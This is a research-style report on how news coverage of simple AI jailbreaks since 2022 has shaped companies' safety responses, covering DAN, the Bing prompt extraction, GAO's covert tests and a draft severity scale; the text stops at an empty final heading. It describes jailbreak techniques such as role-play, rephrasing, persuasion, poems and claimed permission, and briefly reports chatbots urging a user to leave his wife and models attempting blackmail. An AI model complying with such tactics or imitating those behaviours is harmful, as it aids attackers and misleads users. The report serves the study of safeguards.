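# How news coverage of simple AI jailbreaks affects what AI companies say and do about safety

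## What is a simple AI bypass, and how can a company respond when one makes the news?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will discuss almost anything, but their makers try to stop them from helping with some tasks, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer. A safeguard, which the press often calls a "guardrail", is any measure meant to stop a model from giving that kind of help. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks take specialists many hours to build, but a simple bypass needs no technical skill. The user might ask the chatbot to play a part, press it a little, or ask again in other words.

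Journalists have written about simple bypasses since soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, often in a mocking tone. How the companies react is harder to see. Negative coverage might lead a company to strengthen its safeguards, to block only the reported prompt without fixing the underlying weakness, or to tell outsiders less about what goes wrong.

### Why a chatbot refuses

In early 2023, ChatGPT would not explain how to pick a lock, on the grounds that lock-picking is illegal. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that the chatbot might explain if the user first told it to play an evil confidant. The word "jailbreak" comes from iPhone owners, who "jailbroke" their phones to install their own apps.

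The lock-picking refusal came from training. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, which includes facts about locks, chemistry and software. In refusal training, the developer then trains the model on many harmful requests paired with refusals until refusing becomes the likely response, but the facts stay in the model. This is easiest to see in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Basic techniques cheaply remove their trained refusals, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems.

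Because refusal training sometimes fails, the larger developers add other layers of protection around the model. Engineers call this combination of imperfect layers "defence in depth". One layer is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Monitoring works more slowly, by searching past conversations for patterns of misuse. OpenAI told Metz that it warns or suspends users who keep breaking its rules, and may ban them. Access limits restrict who can use the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model as two products in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

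SecurityWeek reported that when Fable 5's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model answers it instead.

Each layer has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in tests, the company's first set of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computing and made the model refuse slightly more harmless questions, an increase of 0.38%. The next version runs a check that takes very little computing on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. This reduced the extra computing to about 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use.

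A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. This happens largely because models react to how a request looks. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program shares a verb with questions about murder. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) partly attributes false refusals to the stock refusal sentence in the training examples, and *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes exaggerated refusal as a side effect of stronger safety training in general. The link seems strong. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading systems in which a model's safety score and its rate of excessive refusals had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

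A company in trouble over a jailbreak can easily respond by refusing more requests, but this also blocks harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, as a safety margin. It later moved the boundary for biology so that the classifiers would block far fewer harmless questions.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

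A narrow jailbreak unlocks little more than one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies contrasts a single toxic remark with a "recipe" that a user can apply repeatedly, through every step of a harmful project. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the answers they extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

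A reader cannot tell from a screenshot of one bad answer which kind of jailbreak produced it. A simple jailbreak is not necessarily a narrow one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all made by combining simple techniques that were already public.

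### Why language leaves so many ways round

Unlike most software, which accepts a limited set of inputs, a chatbot accepts any sentence in any language it has learned. A person can put the same request as a question, a story, a translation exercise or a scene in a play. The safeguard has to recognise the purpose behind all of these, including versions that nobody has written yet. If it has learned to react partly to surface features, it will block harmless requests that look bad and allow bad ones that look harmless.

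Users can also simply keep trying. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. The tests triggered safeguards, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that the testers bypassed these safeguards with common techniques and got a feasible attack plan from each platform in under 12 hours. The information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours, while a person might have needed weeks.

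A programmer who learns of a flaw in ordinary software can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and send out the correction. A language model has no such lines to rewrite because its behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's logic, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out. Its flaws are therefore often hard to pin down, though they can still be easy to exploit. The company can train the model on new examples, or train a classifier to catch the pattern, and then test whether the change also works against the next variant. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch the copies on other people's machines.

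Sometimes a company would not want to remove the ability that a bypass exposes. The bypass that caused trouble for Fable 5 in June 2026 led the model to find weaknesses in software, which people who defend software need it to do. Willison (2026) quoted an argument that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's fix partly supports that argument, because the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

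How hard jailbreaks are to fix is disputed. Google says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them on speed, as Anthropic had its new classifier ready within three weeks. It provides less evidence about whether a quick fix can also cause users little trouble.

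### Two meanings of "trivial"

A headline that calls a jailbreak trivial may mean that the method was easy or that the result was harmless, and either can be true without the other. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people, such as appeals to authority, could get GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user. The techniques made the model much more likely to comply. In this case the method was easy, and the result was harmless because the insults were aimed only at researchers who had asked for them.

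In the same experiment, the researchers also asked the model for step-by-step instructions for making a drug, GeekWire reported in its account of the 28,000 conversations. The method was just as easy, but the model's maker had good reason to prevent this result. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three newer models and 126,000 conversations, found that persuasion raised compliance with drug-synthesis requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. The first figure deserves at least as much attention as the rise, because it means the models complied more than a third of the time without any persuasion.

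A company can reasonably ignore a simple bypass that only gets a model to produce a rude word, even if many people laugh at it. A bypass that gives access to something dangerous is worse if it is simple, because more people can use it. A draft severity scale from Anthropic therefore scores what an attacker gains separately from how easily the attacker gains it.

### Hardening, theatre and secrecy

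Hardening is a change that makes a whole class of bypasses harder to find or use. It shows when independent testers need more time or skill than before to bypass the system. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking in each for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. An expert found one in the earlier system in 10 minutes using a technique that was already public, but needed over seven hours on the later system and had to invent a new technique.

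That is good evidence that companies can make safeguards harder to break. It is weaker evidence about any single company, because AISI compared two systems rather than retesting one after a repair. The gain was also confined to a heavily defended subject. Davies says his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to break those on other kinds of harm. He attributes the progress mainly to targeted spending by the companies and only slightly to models becoming more capable. If he is right, safeguards improve when a company decides to pay for them, and publicity could plausibly affect that decision.

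Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. With jailbreaks, it is usually a narrow fix, which blocks the prompt from the news story but not slightly altered versions of it. A narrow fix can be a sensible first step on the day of the report, but it becomes theatre when the company presents it as the solution and does nothing more.

In June 2026 Mindgard, a British AI security firm, said that a slightly altered version of a well-known prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. OpenAI added safeguards, and Mindgard then found other ways round them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the BBC's story. But if every system has more jailbreaks, someone will always find another, so finding one doesn't show that the fix was theatre. New prompts would show theatre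 if they closely resembled the old one and took no more effort to find. Company figures on the reported prompt don't settle the matter either. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique reported in June in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover variants of the technique. Independent tests on variants could show whether a fix is narrow or makes the system harder to bypass in general.

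Secrecy means the company tells outsiders less. Its signs are fewer published test results, contracts that forbid researchers to discuss their findings, and reports that go unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give examples of the last two. To join Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a researcher must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and needs the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has fixed. OpenAI's equivalent puts all findings under an NDA. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the maker of Grok, a universal jailbreak with evidence that it yielded guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both writers have an interest in this, because they find jailbreaks themselves and want better terms for people who do, but the contract wording comes from the companies.

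A company may stay silent about a bypass because it has too few staff, because its lawyers fear that a written record of a danger will help someone sue, or because it does not want a working method to circulate before it fixes the flaw. Many firms never set up a channel for reporting flaws, so the lack of one is not a reaction to news coverage. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no such channel. Secrecy counts as a response to publicity only if it increases afterward.

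One company can also respond in several of these ways at once. Anthropic keeps its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks under NDA, while its newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks is open to anyone and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing.

### Coverage, disclosure and government pressure

When a company acts in the week after a story, the coverage may not be the cause. A researcher may have told the company about the flaw, and the company might have repaired it with no journalist involved. Government pressure, in the form of an order, an inquiry or the threat of a law, is another possible cause. In the Mindgard case, OpenAI announced its new safeguards after the BBC published its article, but also said that it had looked into the problem Mindgard reported, so either the report or the article could have been enough to prompt the change.

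The government played a much larger part in the Fable 5 case. Researchers at Amazon found the bypass, and the US government learned of their report. On June 12, 2026, three days after release, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. A new classifier and the open reporting channel followed. The case got plenty of coverage, but much of it came after the order. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, published that July, says worry about jailbreaking escalated after the government stepped in. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise attribute the new channel's openness to outside pressure, and the pressure they describe came from the government.

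The most informative cases are therefore those in which a company faced either news coverage or another reason to act, but not both. Examples include a bypass that newspapers mocked but no government cared about, and a serious flaw that a researcher reported privately and no newspaper covered.

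## What has the press reported since 2022, and where do the stories come from?

People began writing about how to get round ChatGPT's safeguards less than a week after its public release. Many early stories were about offensive or silly answers that users had posted for fun. By 2026 more stories were about weapons or hacking, and they usually came from people who test AI systems for a living. The way reporters put these stories together has changed much less.

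### The first screenshots

Vice published *OpenAI's New Chatbot Will Tell You How to Shoplift And Make Explosives* in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. The article showed two conversations side by side, one in which ChatGPT refused to give shoplifting tips and one in which it gave them after the user changed a few words. It called such systems easy to abuse "for all sorts of hilarious and nefarious purposes". For OpenAI's position, Vice quoted the company's website, which already warned that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions". The article therefore mainly added vivid examples of a weakness OpenAI had already disclosed.

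Many people treated jailbreaking as a game. On December 4, the programmer Simon Willison published *A new AI game*, a post about getting ChatGPT to suggest crimes (Willison, 2022).

Other reporters were more worried about prejudice. Steven Piantadosi, who runs a language lab at Berkeley, got ChatGPT to write code that classed only white or Asian men as good scientists. Alba (2022) reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* that OpenAI had since changed the answer to that request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that users give such results a "thumbs down" to help the system improve. Piantadosi objected that this left users to fix a problem that called for a serious look at the system's design and training data.

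Also that month, The Times published the bomb-making story, *ChatGPT bot tricked into giving bomb-making instructions, say developers* (2022). Its main source was Pierguido Iezzi, chief executive of the Italian cybersecurity firm Swascan, who had tested the chatbot with a Catholic priest who teaches ethics. Iezzi would not reveal his exact method, so readers could not verify his account. The article included no statement from OpenAI but mentioned that programmers were blocking other users' tricks as they learned of them.

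The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists 11 early reports under *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*, including nine press articles. Five of the nine have headlines about racism or other bias, two are about sexual content, and only the Times story is about bombs. The list is incomplete (it leaves out Vice's shoplifting story), but it suggests that early coverage was more about what ChatGPT might say than about what someone might do with the answer.

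### DAN and Bing, February 2023

The best-known early jailbreak was a role-play prompt called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A 22-year-old student who gave only his first name, Walker, posted it on Reddit in December 2022. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reported that within days some users found the prompt no longer worked. They reworded it and posted new versions, and the fifth went viral in February. OpenAI declined to comment, though its technology chief had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating ChatGPT every week.

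The Post reported that Walker's original post drew little attention outside the forum, but that the prompt stopped working for some people within days. Users suspected that OpenAI had intervened. If they were right, OpenAI was fixing bypasses before the mainstream press took an interest in them, presumably because its staff also read Reddit.

Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* described the same contest as "something like an arms race". OpenAI declined to comment to Vice as well. Vice's reporters did try the prompt themselves, after OpenAI appeared to have added filters. ChatGPT still agreed to play DAN but refused the worst requests even in character.

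On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. A day later Kevin Liu, a student on leave from Stanford, got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions, as Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reported. The instructions included a rule against revealing them. Microsoft declined to comment to the Post, but by that Friday it seemed to have blocked Liu's method, according to WinBuzzer (2023). Liu expected that other methods would still work. Another student had already obtained the same text with a different prompt.

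Then Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, spent two hours talking to the chatbot, which told him it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Fortune (2023) noted that the newspaper put the exchange on its front page. Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone, so this was partly a bypass and partly a chatbot behaving strangely in a long conversation. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, collected the companies' replies. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He said Microsoft might try limiting the length of conversations. The same week, OpenAI published an explanation of how it trains ChatGPT and some of its guidelines for the people who rate answers.

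Microsoft soon limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reported the company's explanation that long sessions can confuse the model. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) attributed the limit to increasingly critical reports in the press and on social media. Both explanations could be true. Scott had mentioned the idea to Roose on the Wednesday, a day before Roose's article came out, but the dated list in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* shows that other unflattering stories were already circulating. This is one of the better early examples of a company changing its product under bad publicity, since Mollman's account mentions no pressure from any government. The limit was crude, because it also cut off harmless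 long conversations.

### Researchers take over, 2023

By April 2023 a small community had formed around jailbreaking. Rachel Metz, whose Bloomberg article supplied the lock-picking example, profiled Alex Albert, a computer science student who ran a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on them. This time OpenAI did comment, and a spokesperson said the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from what they do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering paying people to find weak spots.

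In July researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, showed that they could generate jailbreaks automatically. They developed the method on open-source models and were surprised that it also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Cade Metz (2023) of the New York Times reported this under the headline "Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots". Part of the article ran in print as "Researchers Find A.I. Is Easy to Jailbreak", which is only half right, because anyone could copy a working prompt once it was public, but finding one had taken specialists with mathematical tools.

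The researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods earlier that week, and they kept some working examples out of the paper. Anthropic said it was researching defences and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said it was consistently working on making its models more robust. Google said it had built in important guardrails that it would keep improving. In these statements, none of the companies gave a date or described a specific repair. That may have been honest, since the researchers themselves knew of no way to prevent all such attacks.

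### Car dealers and a parcel firm, winter 2023-24

The next stories to go viral were about businesses that had put chatbots on their websites. In December 2023 a user, Chris Bakke, got the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, to accept one dollar for a large new car. The chatbot called it "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies", a line that Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* and many others repeated. The car's list price was over $76,000, according to Upworthy's *Prankster tricks a GM chatbot*, and the dealer did not honour the deal.

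The chatbot came from Fullpath, which supplies hundreds of dealers. Fullpath took it off the dealer's website. According to Gizmodo Australia, Fullpath's chief executive said that pranksters had tried for hours to trick the chatbot, that it had resisted most attempts, and that it had never revealed confidential data. General Motors, which makes the car, issued a vague statement about the opportunities of generative AI. The Autopian, a car website, tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the posts spread and found that they now refused anything unrelated to cars. It also said it couldn't prove the screenshots were real.

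In January 2024 a customer in Britain got the parcel firm DPD's chatbot to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot and blamed an error after a system update.

These cases were embarrassing but nearly harmless, and the businesses reacted within days. A car dealer loses very little by switching off its chatbot, but OpenAI could hardly do the same with ChatGPT. The jokes were also about the dealer and the parcel firm, so they put much less pressure on the companies that make the underlying models.

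### Official findings and "very simple loopholes", 2024-25

In May 2024 the UK's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. It did not name the models, so the finding embarrassed the whole industry and no single company had to answer for it. In September a hacker known as Amadon got ChatGPT to produce instructions for a fertiliser bomb. He warned OpenAI and also took the story to the news site TechCrunch, according to EM360Tech.

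In December 2024, Gizmodo published *AI Chatbots Can Be Jailbroken to Answer Any Question*, a story about "very simple loopholes". Anthropic had published the research itself, with collaborators including academics from Oxford and Stanford. Each change to a prompt was trivial, such as odd capital letters. But the researchers had written an algorithm that kept making such changes until a chatbot complied, so the attack was easy partly because it was automated. Anthropic said it hoped the findings would help developers see patterns they could defend against.

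Cisco's tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek led to similar headlines in early 2025. The OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, records more such coverage that May, when researchers also complained that the industry was slow to respond. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, two companies that sell AI security, NeuralTrust and SPLX, announced within days that they had got past its safeguards.

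In November 2025, Icaro Lab in Italy reported that harmful requests written as poems succeeded 62% of the time across 25 models, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025). The story suited newspapers because readers could understand the trick at once and it made expensive technology look silly.

### The 2026 coverage

In May 2026, The New York Times published an article surveying weak safeguards, which opened with the poets and put the number of systems fooled by then at 31. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted it as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). The article describes guardrails on many systems as "more like suggestions than barriers".

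In its most useful example, the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole still worked weeks later. According to the article, it stayed open because closing it might also stop companies from testing their own networks. Anthropic's spokesperson answered in general terms that Claude has many layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". Anthropic had not closed the loophole by publication, despite the private report and the coming article in a major newspaper.

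That summer brought the Fable 5 affair, and in July Cisco published tests of whether chatbots would help with biological weapons.

The main story of the autumn was GAO's covert test of four chatbots. GAO dated its report October 16 but released it publicly on November 18, with a 12-minute video titled "GAO Went Undercover to See if AI's Top Platforms Would Create Viable Attack Plans". ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that two platforms produced plans for bombings in major cities and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO checked the bomb plans with the commander of a bomb squad, but did not disclose which platform produced which plan. All four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's cybersecurity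 audits, relayed these assurances but still concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

Other outlets chose different emphases. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) did not mention in its headline that safeguards had worked at first. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) ended its headline with "Despite Initial Safety Refusals". The difference is small, but a reader of Raw Story's headline might think the chatbots had no working safeguards.

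### How a typical story is built

Cade Metz's 2023 article follows the usual pattern. A chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb, then complies after university researchers add something to the request. The companies say they take the matter seriously and are working on it, and an expert warns that more bypasses will follow. The GAO stories three years later have nearly the same structure, with a government agency in place of the university researchers.

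Jailbreak stories rely mostly on the contrast between the chatbot's refusal and its answer. The refusal shows readers that the company meant to prevent the answer, so nobody can excuse it as normal behaviour. Vice presented this contrast in 2022 with paired screenshots and no explanation. The output also has to be shocking enough to print, so stories are more likely to feature bombs or racism than a chatbot that gives slightly too much help with a phishing email.

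The company's response is the part of these stories that varies most. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, encouraged jailbreakers two months later, and thanked the Carnegie Mellon team in July. In the later statements, the company mentions its many protections and promises to keep improving them. A reporter on a deadline can't easily check such a promise, because that would mean testing new variants weeks later. Vice and The Autopian did briefly retry the bypass after an apparent fix.

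Most of these stories also omit the total number of attempts. A screenshot records one success, and the failed attempts rarely appear. Fullpath's chief executive had an obvious interest in saying that his chatbot had resisted most of the pranksters, but it was a fair point. The poetry study and Cisco's tests do report how often the method worked.

### Who supplies the stories

Hobbyists supplied much of the early material, for fun and for status among other hobbyists. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game, and his newsletter had several thousand readers within about two months. Some hobbyists had political motives. The creator of DAN's sixth version told Vice that he disliked ChatGPT's "sociopolitical biases" and wanted to expose them, but also hoped to help programmers improve it. Hobbyists gain little by waiting for a company to fix a problem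 before they post about it, because posting publicly is what brings them enjoyment and recognition.

Academics and their universities gain attention for their research. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore keeps a copy of Dela Cruz (2023), *Researchers Use AI Chatbot to Produce Prompts That Can 'Jailbreak' Other Bots*, a news article about its scientists. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center promoted a single quotation from one of its affiliates in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023), a short notice pointing readers to the New York Times. When Penn Today publicised the persuasion experiments in July 2026, it called the research "timely" and opened with the government's order against Fable 5, although the experiments had tested other models. The attention gives universities a reason to present a technical result as simple and alarming, though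 it doesn't make the research wrong.

Security firms have the most obvious interest in these stories, because they sell protection against what they find. Adversa AI, one such firm, gathered press stories about hacked chatbots into its *ChatGPT digest*, on a page that also invites visitors to book a demonstration. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, from October 2026, is a marketing post by Convective, a consultancy that builds guardrails for businesses, but it includes a useful finding. Analysts at Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, read prompts recovered from attackers' machines and found that in most of the successful bypasses, the attacker simply claimed to have permission. This is better evidence that simple bypasses matter than most of the newspaper demonstrations, because the prompts came from people who were trying to do harm.

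Reporters depend on AI security firms more than a casual reader would notice. The New York Times survey names three outside experts, all chief executives of companies that sell AI security. One of them, Matt Fredrikson, appeared in the same newspaper in 2023 as a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-author of the jailbreak study. He is still a professor, but he now also runs Gray Swan AI. The newspaper disclosed these roles, and people who break safeguards for a living are obvious people to ask. Still, all three could lose business if the problem turned out to be smaller.

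A firm may also go to the press to get an answer. Mindgard received only an automated reply from OpenAI until it contacted the BBC, according to InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026).

Government bodies gain evidence for oversight and help justifying their own existence. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO for its study, and she used the results to warn about terrorists. GAO ran its tests covertly, so it did not need anyone's permission, but other government testers work with the companies. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the guardrails removed, and that Anthropic gave British and American researchers access to its systems. These testers can find much more than an outsider who can only use the chatbot, but they depend on access that a company can withdraw.

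Rivals sometimes supply stories about each other. In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results on the same day. This let both show that they were serious about safety without either looking much worse than the other. The coverage was harsher. In *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, IBTimes UK used a headline saying that the models had "Helped Plan Terror Attacks and Attempted Blackmail", and explained only in the article that they did this with loosened guardrails. After such a headline, a company might reasonably wonder whether to publish its next tests.

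All these suppliers offer bypasses they are willing to make public. According to The Star's reprint, some people who discover a jailbreak keep it to themselves so that the company won't block it. News coverage is therefore a poor guide to which bypasses are in use.

### Mockery and investigation

On July 27, 2026, two technology sites covered what appears to be the same Cisco research. Vivek (2026) wrote *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* for Digital Trends, and the full headline ended with "into coughing up bioweapon recipes". Constantin (2026) wrote *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* for The Next Web. The Digital Trends headline makes the chatbots sound foolish, while The Next Web's names Cisco as the tester and makes a claim that someone could check.

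Upworthy's "Prankster tricks a GM chatbot" is purer mockery, since the joke is the whole story. At the other extreme, ABC's headline about "viable" attack plots makes clear that this was a test and that safeguards existed. But a headline doesn't reliably show how much work went into a story. For "Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN," a headline that sounds like a joke, the Post's reporter interviewed the prompt's inventor, followed its successive versions and asked OpenAI about them. The Autopian also investigated a joke, testing the chatbots and admitting what it couldn't confirm.

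A company can respond to a mocking story by blocking the embarrassing example. This works less well when an investigation describes its tests, because someone can repeat them.

### Has anyone measured the tone?

No content analysis seems to have sampled jailbreak stories and counted how many are mocking, how many include a company's reply or how many return to check the fix. Researchers have analysed how the press covers AI more generally, including which risks get attention in different countries. Columbia Journalism Review interviewed academics and journalists about the framing of chatbots and gathered figures on the volume of online and television coverage.

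The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026) compares how 11 outlets covered the GAO report. It found one difference in naming, two in framing and none over the facts. The outlets differed mainly in whether they led with the safeguards that had triggered or those that had failed, but also in how much they told readers about the study's limits, such as that GAO had tested each platform only once. Walsh had used the word "failed" himself, so it was not a journalist's exaggeration, though GAO's written report was more careful.

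Language models made this comparison, which covers a single event that most outlets treated seriously. It can't show whether coverage since 2022 has been mostly mocking or has become less so. The impression that reporters often laugh at these failures is based on examples, and people remember and share the funniest ones.

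## How well do the headlines track the danger?

Simple jailbreaks make good news stories whether or not the results are dangerous. There is some reason to expect the easy ones to be less harmful, because AI companies put the most effort into safeguards on the subjects that worry them most. The easy bypasses that remain therefore tend to be in subjects that worry them less. Davies' comparison of safeguards on biological misuse with those on other subjects fits this pattern.

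### A draft scale for severity

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with partner organisations. The company said that AI developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with CVSS, the severity score that security teams use for software flaws.

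The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each step up to mean a jailbreak several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that makes experts much faster. The score falls if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
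- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI systems an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0.

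If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then raise that level, for instance because nobody can fix the problem soon, but can't lower it.

A headline like "anyone can do it" is about the last two axes, which count only once the first is above zero. Under this scale's definition of discoverability, a newspaper also makes a jailbreak more severe if it prints the working prompt for a technique that a researcher has kept confidential.

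### Working two examples

Anthropic's best example is Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a huge number of programs contain. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would have helped an attacker a great deal and been serious. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

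A jailbreak that gives attackers new abilities would look the same in a screenshot as one that doesn't, because the model does the same thing in both cases. To tell them apart, a reporter would have to find out what attackers could already do without the model, which usually means asking someone who knows the field.

For a second example, imagine a story about a chatbot that will "teach anyone to hack". The chatbot refuses to explain a well-known attack on websites, but explains it when asked again. The bypass would get full marks for discoverability, since the article describes it, and a high score for ease. It might even score decently for breadth, if asking twice also works for other textbook attacks. But the explanation adds nothing to what beginners' tutorials already teach, so the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0.

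*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in its own examples, Anthropic gave a rating of CJS-0 to an attack on databases that appears in common tutorials, and CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. A newspaper could call either method trivial, and the two would be equally newsworthy.

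The zero rule matters a lot here, and other scoring systems don't necessarily have one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the score used by a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It runs from 0 to 10. How many models and vendors a technique affects makes up 40% of the score, how well it adapts to different subjects 30%, and how dangerous the output is the remaining 30%. A technique that worked everywhere and produced nothing dangerous could therefore score 7 by the formula alone. (0DIN also checks the content of answers before it accepts a submission, which should keep out many such cases.)

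### Objections to the first axis

Anthropic had a stake in how its scale treats capability gain, because its dispute with the US government in June had centred on whether the Fable 5 bypass gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had also cited breadth in its defence, saying that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 despite thousands of hours of red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it).

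The principle is still reasonable. If a dozen other models will find a flaw in a program, blocking one model from finding it does little to stop attackers and hinders the people trying to fix it.

Anthropic judges a jailbreak by how much it adds to tools that are already public, and those tools increasingly include other AI models. The weakness of this comparison is that as the models improve, each new jailbreak may add little to what attackers already have. Every company could then truthfully describe its own jailbreak as minor, even while attackers as a whole become much better equipped.

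The zero rule is also easy to apply too broadly, because a jailbreak can help an attacker without revealing any secret. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's framework also counts jailbreaks that greatly reduce the expertise, time or resources an attack needs. By that standard, the attack plans that GAO's testers obtained would probably not score zero if the scale covered physical attacks, because the chatbots saved so much time.

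### What an attack success rate counts

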